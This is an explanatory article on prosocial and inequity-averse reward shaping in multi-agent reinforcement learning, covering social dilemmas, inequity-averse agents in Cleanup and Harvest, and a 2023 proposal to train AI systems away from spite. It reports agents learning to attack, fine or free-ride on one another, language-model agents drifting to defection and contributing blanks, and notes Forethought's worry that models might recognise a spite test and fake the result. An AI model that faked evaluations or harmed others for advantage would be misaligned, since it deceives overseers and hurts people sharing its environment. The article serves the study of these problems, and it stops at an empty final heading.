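# Prosocial and inequity-averse reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning

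## How agents learn from reward, and when harming others pays

Prosocial reward shaping is a group of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs (agents) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent normally learns to maximise its own reward, so it can learn to take from others or get them out of the way if that increases its reward. Prosocial shaping changes the reward during training so that it also depends on how the other agents fare. A designer might penalise unequal rewards or give every agent the group's total. Shaping can remove a harmful strategy, redirect it, or only suppress it while the shaped reward lasts. Which of these happens depends a good deal on why the strategy increased the agent's reward.

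### Reward, policy and return

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the reward added up over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

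r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 1, a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as an immediate one, and the return can be infinite if the run never ends. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

The agent isn't told which action was right, so it tries actions, some at random, and shifts towards those that preceded higher returns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the return that follows from each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. An action that earns no immediate reward can therefore gain value from the later rewards it makes possible, and agents often learn to harm others this way.

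### Several learners at once

The standard model for more than one learner is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all players' actions. Each player i also has its own reward function, rᵢ, which depends on the state and all players' actions. In most of the relevant experiments, a player sees only part of the state. Each player tries to maximise its own expected discounted return, which depends on every player's policy.

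Learning is harder for an agent when others are learning too, because a policy that suited their earlier behaviour may stop working once they change. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents that each treated the other as part of the environment, so each agent's environment kept changing as the other learned. Suppose an agent has learned that it gets more reward by leaving a patch of apples to regrow. If its neighbour then learns to strip the patch, the first agent gets no reward for leaving it alone.

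How much a player can gain by harming others depends on how the players' reward functions relate. In a constant-sum game the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. In a common-interest game all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game the players can gain together but can also gain at one another's expense.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

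The best-known mixed-motive game has two players and two actions. Leibo and colleagues give it these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Against a partner who cooperates with probability q, a learner therefore averages 3q by cooperating and 1 + 3q by defecting. This one-point gap drives the learning, and it stays the same even as the partner grows less cooperative and both averages fall, so neither player's own reward ever pushes it back towards cooperation. Both players drift towards defection and finish with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

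Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, which earns 4 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Fear is the wish to avoid being exploited, because against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, but other social dilemmas have only one, and a remedy for greed may not reduce fear.

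When the same two players meet many times and can remember earlier rounds, a policy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish partner. Plain reinforcement learners tend not to find such policies. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in large language models, even though these start out with a great deal of human social behaviour in their training data. They trained models from several families, each on its own reward, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the name of the game removed and the actions relabelled A and B. Every model's payoff began above that for mutual defection and drifted down towards it. In a variant where the agents also met earlier versions of themselves, the average payoff ended at 1.0 a round.

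### When harm takes skill

Real conflicts rarely come down to a single choice between cooperating and defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore built games in which cooperation and defection are whole policies that an agent has to learn. In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples, each worth 1. A collected apple grows back after a set delay. Each player also has a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no points and takes no points directly from the victim, so the only benefit is the chance to collect apples alone while the other player is gone.

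After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam heavily where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time. They used it much less where apples were plentiful. The researchers then matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones and tabulated the average payoffs. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

The agents' design also affected how often they attacked. Agents with a higher discount factor attacked more readily, probably because the benefit of removing a rival arrives late. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to aiming at a moving rival being harder than picking fruit. In a companion game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together, and the coordinated hunt is the harder skill. There, agents with larger networks cooperated more. Extra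 capacity seems to go into whichever profitable strategy is difficult to learn, so more capable learners are not more harmful in general.

### Changing what the agent is paid

The reward that the environment itself pays is the extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is a term the designer adds to it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call the sum the agent's subjective reward, and its general form is short:

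uᵢ = rᵢ + (a term that depends on the others' rewards or on a norm)

The agent trains on uᵢ. What it actually earns in the environment is still rᵢ.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what such a term can do. If each player adds w times the other's payoff to its own, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3w to each player and mutual defection 1 + w, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 4w. Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 3 + 3w exceeds 4, and against a defector when 4w exceeds 1 + w. Both conditions hold exactly when w is greater than one third, so above that weight cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and the dilemma disappears. The designer wants this change in which policy is best, whereas potential-based shaping, a more familiar technique for speeding up learning, provably leaves the best policies unchanged. The extrinsic payoffs are still 3, 0,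 4 and 1, so if someone later trains the same agent on rᵢ alone, defection is again worth one point more.

The added term comes in four main families:

- Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty when the agent earns less than others (disadvantageous, a simple model of envy) or more than others (advantageous, a simple model of guilt).
- Social value orientation (SVO) sets a target division of reward between the agent and the others, written as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and penalises departures from it.
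- Collective return replaces the agent's own reward with the total for the group.
- Norm penalties subtract reward when the agent breaks a rule, whoever gains or loses by the breach.

Rewarding every agent with the collective return removes the incentive to pursue private gain, but it can cause the well-known lazy agent problem. An agent shares in the team's reward even when it does nothing, and its unskilled early attempts lower the team's score, so it can learn to stay out of the way. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals scored. The weaker player's shots go in less often, so it learns to stop shooting.

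The same problem occurs in teams of language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared reward among five recurring failures of such teams. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning, with both receiving a single reward for the final answer. With training, the reasoning agent came to contribute little, often returning blanks or copying the planner, and the pair's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to a second cause besides the shared reward, a detail of the training formula that favoured conversations with fewer turns. Removing it reduced the free-riding but did not eliminate it.

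### Three kinds of harm

An agent may lower another's reward for quite different reasons, and a record of who lost what can look the same in every case.

An agent can harm others as a side effect of pursuing its own reward, as when it strips an orchard because apples earn it reward and leaves none for its neighbour. It can also harm them as a means to something else, as when an agent in Gathering removes a rival to get at the apples, or when a player fines another to stop it overharvesting. Finally, harm can be the agent's goal. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call this spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, and propose shaping rewards against it. They define an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". This includes an agent that values the suffering only of those who wronged it, but not one that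 punishes them only to deter them.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for telling an agent's aims from its side effects. An agent acted to bring about an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been going to happen anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. The money was his aim, because he would not have lit the fire if he had been going to get it anyway. He would still have lit it if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

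Their definition counts a means as intended along with the end it serves, so it does not by itself separate deterrence or competition from spite. Separating them requires applying the same test to whatever the harm leads to. In Gathering, an agent would have no use for the beam if its rival were going to be absent anyway, so the rival's removal is intended, not a side effect. If the rival stayed but the agent were guaranteed all the apples it could have gathered alone, an agent that fired to get apples would no longer have a reason to fire, while a spiteful agent still would.

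Harming another player may benefit an agent even when no gain is visible. Hughes and colleagues found that agents with an envy penalty would press a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although pressing it brought them no extrinsic reward. Pressing the button reduced the penalty by narrowing the gap between the two players, though from outside it looks like spite. If the gap were going to close by itself, the agent would have nothing to gain from pressing the button.

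### Why the reward record often cannot settle it

In a two-player constant-sum game, the rewards always add up to a constant c, so r₁ = c − r₂ and maximising one's own reward is the same objective as minimising the opponent's. An observer therefore cannot tell from play in such a game whether a player likes to win or likes others to lose. In a mixed-motive game, the two objectives can lead to different choices. Suppose a player can choose either 3 points for each player or 1 for itself and 0 for the other. A player maximising its own reward chooses the first option, while one minimising the other's reward chooses the second.

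The difficulty also arises outside constant-sum games. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions an observer can tell apart using various kinds of data about behaviour. Often several fit equally well, even with unlimited data. The researchers add that this ambiguity is harmless when all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. That condition may not hold for harmful behaviour, because greed, deterrence and spite may lead to the same actions throughout training and to different ones only when the apples become plentiful or the rival stops competing.

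So evidence about motive has to come from varying the situation, and Gathering supplies some. Agents attacked less when apples were abundant, as we would expect if they attacked to get more apples rather than out of spite. But Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents for each level of abundance. Their result shows which behaviour a given reward and environment produce, but not how an agent trained with scarce apples would behave if it were moved to an environment with plenty. Similarly, the behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' test assumes that an agent adapts whenever adapting would serve it better. A network that is no longer being trained may, from something closer to habit than malice, keep firing at a rival that no longer stands in its way.

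## The 2023 proposal to train AI systems away from spite

In September 2023 Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering from AI, published a plan for making AI systems less likely to be spiteful. It proposes several changes to training, including prosocial reward shaping. The plan addresses the case in which alignment has failed and a powerful AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Even then, they argue, it matters whether those goals include harming others, and developers who fail at alignment might still be able to influence that. They focus on preferences because agents generally try to keep their preferences, so early influence on preferences could last longer than influence on tactics.

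The plan came without experiments. It rests on game theory, analogies with human spite and reasoning about what machine learning tends to select.

### What spite adds to a conflict

The definition of spite covers three kinds. Under generalised spite, an agent values frustrating any other agent. A vengeful agent values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. Group-specific spite targets members of a particular group. Macé and colleagues note that among people, generalised spite is rare, vengefulness is very common, and hostility to outsiders seems to have played a large role in genocides.

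Spite is a concern partly because it makes agents more willing to fight. Suppose two AIs are dividing 10 units of a resource. A fight would destroy 4 units and give each an even chance of taking the remaining 6, so each expects 3 from fighting. A selfish agent accepts any share above 3, so two selfish agents could agree to any division between 3–7 and 7–3. Now suppose each agent values an outcome as its own share minus half of the other's. Fighting is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to each, and each accepts only shares above about 4.33. If each subtracts all of the other's share, only the even split remains, and both agents are indifferent between that and a fight.

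Real bargainers don't know exactly what the other side will accept, so a narrower range makes it more likely that somebody demands too much. Macé and colleagues add that spite could keep aligned AIs from forming alliances that would deter misaligned ones.

The other reason is that an agent that values harm for its own sake has a motive to cause suffering whenever it can, even when there is nothing to bargain over.

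### Four ways training could select for spite

Macé and colleagues describe four routes by which a learning system might acquire such a preference.

If developers keep whichever agent in a group scores highest, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by lowering the others' scores. A preference for harming the others is then a direct proxy for reward, because it leads to the behaviour that training selects. Zero-sum games create the same pressure.

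A model trained to copy a person who retaliates even when it gains them nothing may copy the retaliation. A system that learns a reward function from the same person's behavior may infer that people want retaliation. Human negotiators often overestimate how much the other side's gain is their own loss, so a model could also pick up hostile tactics from people who have made that mistake but aren't spiteful.

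Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would answer a single defection by defecting forever, a policy called grim trigger. If cooperation holds throughout training, neither carries out the threat, so it never lowers their reward and they have no incentive to soften it. After deployment, one accidental defection could set off permanent retaliation, which would be a generalisation failure. Human revenge may similarly extend to situations where it no longer serves its purpose. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which reports that people fit a punishment to the offence more than to its deterrent effect, and take revenge in laboratory games on partners they know they won't meet again.

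Spite can act as a commitment device. An agent that visibly enjoys harming others may frighten them into giving way, so training can favour the preference even though acting on it lowers the agent's own payoff. This route has the most developed theory.

### How a taste for harm can earn more

In the theory, called indirect evolution, agents choose the actions that best satisfy their own preferences, but selection acts on the payoffs those actions earn. A preference spreads if the agents that hold it earn high payoffs, whether or not they care about payoffs. One reader of the forum copy of the plan by Macé and colleagues asked how spite could be both a commitment device and an end in itself. It can be both, since the agent wants the harm for its own sake and selection preserves that desire because it raises the agent's payoff.

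Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, applied the approach to altruism and found that the outcome depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Actions are substitutes if, when one player does more, the other gains less by doing more. In Chicken, for example, the more likely one driver is to keep going straight, the less the other gains by doing so.

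Competition between two firms works the same way. Suppose the market price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If firm 1 makes x₁ units and firm 2 makes x₂, firm 1's profit is

π₁ = (12 − x₁ − x₂) x₁

A selfish firm does best by producing 6 − x₂/2. Two selfish firms each make 4 units and earn 16.

If firm 1 instead maximises π₁ − ⅓π₂, it counts a third of its rival's profit as a loss to itself. Its best output becomes 6 − x₂/3, which is higher than before at any level of x₂, because producing more reduces the rival's profit. If firm 2 is selfish and knows firm 1's objective, it produces less. The two settle at 4.8 and 3.6 units, with profits of 17.28 and 12.96, and the spiteful firm earns more than it would have by maximising only its own profit.

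Firm 1 earns more because firm 2 cuts its output. Had firm 2 stayed at 4 units, firm 1 would have earned only 15.36 from its 4.8 units. In general, raising output by δ above the selfish level lowers the firm's profit by δ² if the rival doesn't respond, but a selfish rival that anticipates the increase cuts its own output by δ/2, which adds 2δ + δ²/2 to the firm's profit. For small δ, the gain is much larger than the loss. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) makes this point for games in general: a slight bias away from maximising one's payoff directly reduces that payoff by a negligible amount, while its effect on the opponent can be substantial.

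The four possible pairings give these profits, with the row firm's first:

| | Rival selfish | Rival spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16, 16 | 12.96, 17.28 |
| Spiteful | 17.28, 12.96 | 13.5, 13.5 |

The choice between spiteful and selfish preferences is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A firm earns more if it is spiteful, whatever its rival's preferences, but two spiteful firms each earn less than two selfish ones.

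The weight of one third is the evolutionarily stable level for this market. More generally, if each unit of the rival's output lowers a firm's price by b, the stable weight on the rival's profit is −b/(2 + b). According to Heifetz and colleagues, the 1998 version of Bester and Güth's model let players be altruistic or selfish but never spiteful, and with b above zero it predicted selfishness. Bolle and Possajennikov, in separate papers of 2000, allowed negative weights and found that spite emerged. Heifetz and colleagues then proved that for b between 0 and 2/5, a population that starts with every type, from fully altruistic to fully spiteful, converges on this moderate level of spite. The proof doesn't cover b = 1, the case in the table, where the result is that the weight is stable against rare newcomers.

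Their general formula also shows that the same selection process can favor spite or moderate altruism, depending on whether agents' actions are substitutes or complements. A spiteful player shifts its action in whichever direction hurts its rival. If actions are substitutes, the rival responds by shifting the opposite way, which in a symmetric game helps the spiteful player. If actions are complements, the rival's response hurts the spiteful player, and moderate altruism spreads instead.

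### When others cannot see the preference

The results so far depend on each firm knowing whether its rival is spiteful. If a spiteful firm enters a population of selfish ones and nobody can tell it apart, its rival keeps producing 4 units. The spiteful firm produces about 4.67 and earns 15.56, less than the 16 a selfish firm would have earned. Spite wouldn't persist in an entirely spiteful population under these conditions either. Each firm there produces 4.5 units and earns 13.5, while an unrecognised selfish firm would produce 3.75 and earn 14.06.

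Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that, in general, selection doesn't favour caring about others' payoffs, whether kindly or spitefully, when agents can't observe one another's preferences. But partial visibility can be enough for selection to favour such preferences. In a related example about overconfidence, Heifetz and colleagues found that the surviving bias shrinks as players observe each other's preferences less often, and disappears only if they never observe them.

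Dekel and colleagues also found that spite is vulnerable when preferences are fully visible. If evolution can produce any preferences, a wasteful population can be invaded through what game theorists call a secret handshake. Newcomers could produce 4.5 units against the spiteful firms and earn the same 13.5, but recognise each other and produce only 3, earning 18 each. Because they would earn more on average, they would take over the population.

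DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, also point out that the older models assume agents always play a best response given their preferences. An agent that commits to an action, whatever the other player wants, can do as well. In the example, a firm known to always produce 4.5 units earns 13.5 against a spiteful rival, the same as another spiteful firm would earn, so spite is no longer the only stable outcome.

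Their remedy is to penalise strategies for complexity. In a single game, this makes spite harder to sustain, because a fixed action is simpler than working out a best response, and the only stable strategy left is to play the ordinary selfish equilibrium. Over many different games, having preferences can become the simpler option, since an agent needs only one set of preferences but would need a separate fixed action for each game. With a large enough penalty for game-specific rules, populations in their numerical experiments converged on agents that maximise an altruistic or spiteful utility function. They argue that the secret handshake also fails once complexity is penalised, because its users need rules both for imitating others and for recognising each other.

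A neural network trained on many games looks more like the second case than the first, but the penalty in the model represents the burden that thinking places on evolved animals. Whether training imposes a similar penalty is a guess. The model also assumes that players can see each other's preferences, though the paper acknowledges that players often have reason to send false signals about them.

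### The proposed changes to training

Macé and colleagues propose changes both to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, and to the data and environments:

- Add a prosocial term to the loss.
- Where models interact, select them on absolute performance instead of relative performance.
- Search for inputs that provoke conflict, and penalise spiteful responses.
- Replace zero-sum games with tasks that build the same skills, unless a safety method such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other, needs the contest.
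- Remove environments with strategic substitutes.
- Tell human demonstrators how to behave in tasks with several agents, and filter the data that models imitate.

Selecting on absolute performance addresses the direct proxy but not the commitment route. In the market above, selection already depends only on each firm's own profit, yet spite still spreads.

A prosocial term can counter spite if its weight is large enough. Suppose selection scores each firm on its own profit plus w times its rival's. Against a selfish rival that anticipates its behavior, a spiteful firm that produces δ above the selfish level raises its own profit by 2δ − δ²/2 and lowers the rival's by 4δ − δ²/4. At w = ½, the weighted loss exceeds the gain at every level of spite. A smaller weight would still reward mild spite. This threshold is specific to this market, so a designer would need to work out the incentives in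 another environment before applying it there.

Excluding games with strategic substitutes from training would also remove the advantage of spite as a commitment, but it would make training somewhat less realistic. Standoffs and competition over output have this structure, and an agent never trained on them would be poorly prepared for them. Macé and colleagues accept that they need to show their changes don't make AI systems much less competitive, since developers would otherwise have little reason to adopt them. They also want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour when that deters it, so they need tests that distinguish useful punishment from spite.

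### Would a less spiteful AI get worse deals?

If a reputation for spite makes others concede to an AI, removing its spite could encourage them to demand more. Macé and colleagues take this objection seriously because the disadvantaged AI might be an aligned one, bargaining on behalf of human values against misaligned competitors.

They expect the loss to be small. Competitors may not know enough about how an AI was trained to notice that it has become less spiteful, or may already have committed to a bargaining position. They also expect the changes to matter most where alignment has failed, in which case people don't need to protect the bargaining power of the AI that gets the worse deal. Overall, they judge reducing spite to be "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

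The market example supports the point about information. Two spiteful firms earn 13.5 each. If one becomes selfish, its profit falls to 12.96 if the rival notices the change and rises to 14.06 if it doesn't. The danger of exploitation therefore depends on the same visibility that makes spite profitable as a commitment.

Removing spite is safe if other agents can't read an AI's preferences, but in that case the commitment route would not have produced much spite to remove. Removal can be safe and the commitment route can still produce spite if agents come to know each other well over many rounds of training and then deal with strangers after release. Otherwise, the case for removing spite rests mainly on the other three routes, which don't require preferences to be visible.

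A larger doubt is whether developers can shape the goals of a misaligned AI in any lasting way. This depends partly on whether motives formed early in training survive into the final system. Macé and colleagues said they weren't confident that such shaping would be possible, but they continued because nothing known about alignment seemed to rule it out and some of the changes looked easy to make. They also said that evidence about how developers train their systems would change how important they considered the work.

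A reader commenting on the forum copy of the plan by Macé and colleagues observed that language models had not yet gone through a phase of competition with other agents. In 2023, that was a fair reason to discount the direct proxy and commitment routes for these models, but not imitation, since human text contains plenty of revenge. It is a weaker reason now that researchers train language models against one another, as Piche and colleagues did in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

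Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes up the proposal in *Project Ideas* (2024) and includes freedom from spite among the traits worth wanting even in a misaligned AI. It suggests an experiment that was not in the original plan, which would train some models only on zero-sum games and others on cooperative or mixed-motive games as well, then compare how spiteful they become. It also argues that spite might be easier to influence than obedience to human correction, which could be an unnatural property for a model to learn.

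Forethought is more doubtful about fine-tuning a finished model to behave well in situations that developers can stage. The most important situations are those in which people have lost some control, and these are hard to stage. Fine-tuning might produce a shallow fix that covers only the cases tested, whereas a difference that appears after a large change in architecture or pretraining data is more likely to be deep. Developers could also train several models under different conditions, test them all for spite and deploy the best, but Forethought regards this as a last resort because the models might work out what the test is for and fake the result.

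## Inequity-averse agents in the Cleanup and Harvest games

Hughes and colleagues tested a prosocial reward term in 2018, five years before the plan by Macé and colleagues, and later work on prosocial shaping often cites their experiment. They penalised agents for unequal rewards in Cleanup and Harvest, two games where selfish learners ruin a shared resource. The penalty helped in both games, but in one it worked by making agents fine each other, and the fines lost the group a lot of reward.

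### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

The penalty comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Economists have used it to explain why people in laboratory games reject unfair offers or share money with strangers. If N players earn r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − αᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

A player's utility is its own payoff, rᵢ, minus an envy penalty and a guilt penalty. The envy penalty is α times the total amount by which richer players are ahead, divided by the number of other players. The guilt penalty is calculated the same way, using β and the amounts by which poorer players are behind. If one of five players earns 10 and the others earn 14, 10, 6 and 6, one player is ahead of it by 4 and two are behind it by 4 each, so its utility is 10 − α − 2β.

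Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β, because most people mind being behind more than being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula can remove the greed motive for defecting but not the fear motive. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1, because the players' payoffs are equal in each case. A lone defector's utility falls from 4 to 4 − 4β, so if β is above one quarter, exploiting a cooperator is worth less than cooperating with it. The exploited cooperator's utility falls from 0 to −4α, so envy strengthens the fear motive. A player with this utility cooperates only if it expects the other to cooperate. By contrast, adding more than a third of the other player's payoff made cooperation the better choice whatever the other did.

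### From one payoff to a stream of rewards

The formula assumes that each player receives one payoff at the end. In a game that lasts a thousand steps, players eat their apples at different moments, so a step-by-step comparison would put an agent ahead whenever it ate and behind whenever somebody else did, even if everyone ate equally often. Hughes and colleagues therefore kept a fading total of each player's rewards, called a trace:

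eᵢᵗ = γλ eᵢᵗ⁻¹ + rᵢᵗ

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that makes old rewards fade faster. The agent's subjective reward at each step is the Fehr–Schmidt utility with traces in place of payoffs inside the penalties:

uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − αᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − βᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

Every agent could observe all agents' reward traces at every step. This is a strong assumption outside a simulation, where agents rarely know each other's rewards.

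The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even a guilt weight of 0.05 can have a large effect, because the agent is penalized at every step for as long as the gap lasts. If γλ were 0.95, an apple would add 1 to the trace when eaten, 0.95 at the next step, then about 0.9, and so on, for a total of 20 across all steps. For an agent that stayed ahead of everyone throughout, the total guilt penalty would be 0.05 × 20 = 1, equal to the reward for the apple.

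### The rules of the two games

In both games, five agents share a grid, and each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself. They learn independently, each from its own subjective reward. The only positive reward from the environment is 1 for each apple collected.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and the more waste there is in a river some distance away, the more slowly they grow. At high levels of waste, none grow. Waste appears in the river at random, on about half of all steps, until it covers 40% of the water. Every episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so no agent can eat until one goes to the river and clears waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river can't pick apples. Cleanup is therefore a public goods dilemma, in which an individual gives up reward to provide something that everyone can use.

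Harvest has no river. An apple grows back at a rate that depends on how many other apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An agent that takes every apple in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. Agents collect far more apples over the 1,000 steps if they pick from dense patches and leave thin ones alone, but a neighbour may take any apple an agent leaves. This is a commons dilemma, in which restraint benefits the group.

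Agents in both games also have a fining beam. A hit reduces the firing agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss carries no penalty. Unlike a hit in Gathering, a fine leaves the target in play, so a selfish agent has much less reason to fire.

### Checking that the games are dilemmas

A payoff table can show whether a two-player game is a social dilemma, but a five-player game would need a table with five dimensions. Hughes and colleagues therefore used a Schelling diagram, which plots one player's payoff against the number of other players who cooperate, from zero to four. One line shows what the player earns by cooperating, and the other shows what the player earns by defecting.

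For the game to count as a dilemma, a player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than it would as a lone cooperator. For some number of other cooperators, a player must also earn more by defecting than by cooperating. This advantage gives players the fear motive if it occurs when few others cooperate, and the greed motive if it occurs when many do.

Cooperation in a game with many moves can't be defined in advance, so the researchers trained cooperating and defecting policies by changing the environment. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they made free-riders by removing some agents' cleaning beam, and gave the other agents a small share of the group's reward so that they would clean. The diagrams for both games met the conditions for a social dilemma. This result applies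 only to the policies they trained. A better policy might escape the dilemma, but the selfish agents in the main experiment didn't find one.

Hughes and colleagues call both games intertemporal because defecting is the best policy over any short enough period, and the damage comes later.

### What guilt and envy did

Selfish agents failed in both games. The researchers then tested guilt and envy separately.

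In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt penalty learned to keep the river clean. Typically two of them did most of the cleaning, and the group's total reward rose well above that of selfish agents. The penalty worked only when it was widespread in the group. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since an agent without the penalty can eat the apples that grow because others clean the river. Envy did not improve results in this game.

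In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, and a single envious agent was enough. That agent fined the ones that overharvested, and they learned to hold back.

The size of the fine explains why an envious agent fires so readily. Suppose its trace is 10 below one rival's and well above everyone else's. With α = 5, it loses 5 × 10/4 = 12.5 at every step. Fining the rival lowers the agent's own reward by 1 but takes 50 off the rival's trace, which eliminates both the gap and the penalty. As with the button that destroyed apples, the agent only needs a reason to narrow the gap, not concern for the orchard. The orchard survived because of these fines, though it is harder to say whether they are better described as enforcing a norm or as spite.

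Each fining hit removes 51 points from the group's total reward, as much as 51 apples are worth. Fines offset so much of the gain in Harvest that the number of apples eaten rose much more than the total reward did. The fines that resulted from envy still harmed the group, but less than the behavior they replaced.

### Why the timing of the penalty matters

Hughes and colleagues argue that, besides changing the payoffs, inequity aversion helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a later reward. This problem gets harder as the delay grows. In Harvest, a selfish agent that strips a patch eventually suffers for it, but the loss arrives hundreds of steps later, mixed up with the effects of everything that it and four others have done since. In their account, inequity aversion acts as an early warning because free-riding brings quick gains, which soon open a gap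 between players and trigger an immediate penalty.

Delaying the same penalties stopped guilt from helping in Cleanup and envy from leading to effective policing in Harvest. If the penalties had worked only by reducing the total reward for selfishness, the delay should have done less harm. The result suggests that the agents relied on receiving each penalty soon after the action that caused it.

It also helps to explain why each penalty suits one game. In Cleanup, an agent that has eaten more than the others is penalized for as long as it stays ahead. If it cleans, apples grow, the others eat and the penalty shrinks, and the agent can learn that connection by trial and error. In Harvest, who is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be, so guilt is a noisy signal of whether an agent is overharvesting. A fine is a much clearer signal because the agent receives it while stripping the patch.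 Fining a free-rider in Cleanup may make it try something else, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

Hughes and colleagues add a small model that shows why guilt needs numbers. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns c, a defector earns a larger amount d, and a fraction p of a large group cooperates. A defector is ahead of each cooperator by d − c, so guilt costs it β(d − c)p. Cooperation becomes the better choice when this exceeds the d − c that defecting gains, which happens when

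βp > 1

With β = 2, guilt deters defection only when more than half the group is already cooperating, because otherwise a defector has too few poorer players around it to feel much guilt. This β applies to a whole payoff at once, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05 applied to agents at every step. Cleanup produces early cooperators because no agent can learn to eat until one has cleaned. In Harvest, agents first learn to grab apples, so guilt cannot produce cooperation, but envious agents have defectors to fine.

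The model was designed to fit existing results, and its account of envy depends on the assumption that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give reasons to expect this, such as the risk that another policer will retaliate, but an agent driven by envy fines whoever has more reward than it does.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later applied the same form of penalty to cleaning in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a study with human players. An agent loses reward if it has cleaned less than the group average, and loses a smaller amount if it has cleaned more. By the end of training, the penalties were tiny compared with the reward from apples. The researchers concluded that the penalty had mainly led the group to explore policies that include cleaning, and that the agents had not developed a preference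 for altruism.

The researchers also had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. People cleaned much more when they could tell each other apart and see who had contributed than when everyone else looked the same. Agents with the new penalty showed the same pattern, and both people and agents took turns at the river. The researchers expect that the 2018 agents would not behave this way, because those agents react to how rewards are distributed and gain nothing from information about who is who. That counts against inequity aversion as an explanation of how people solve this game, but not against using it to train agents. A drawback of the new penalty is that the designer has to specify in advance what counts as a contribution.

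### How the method has held up

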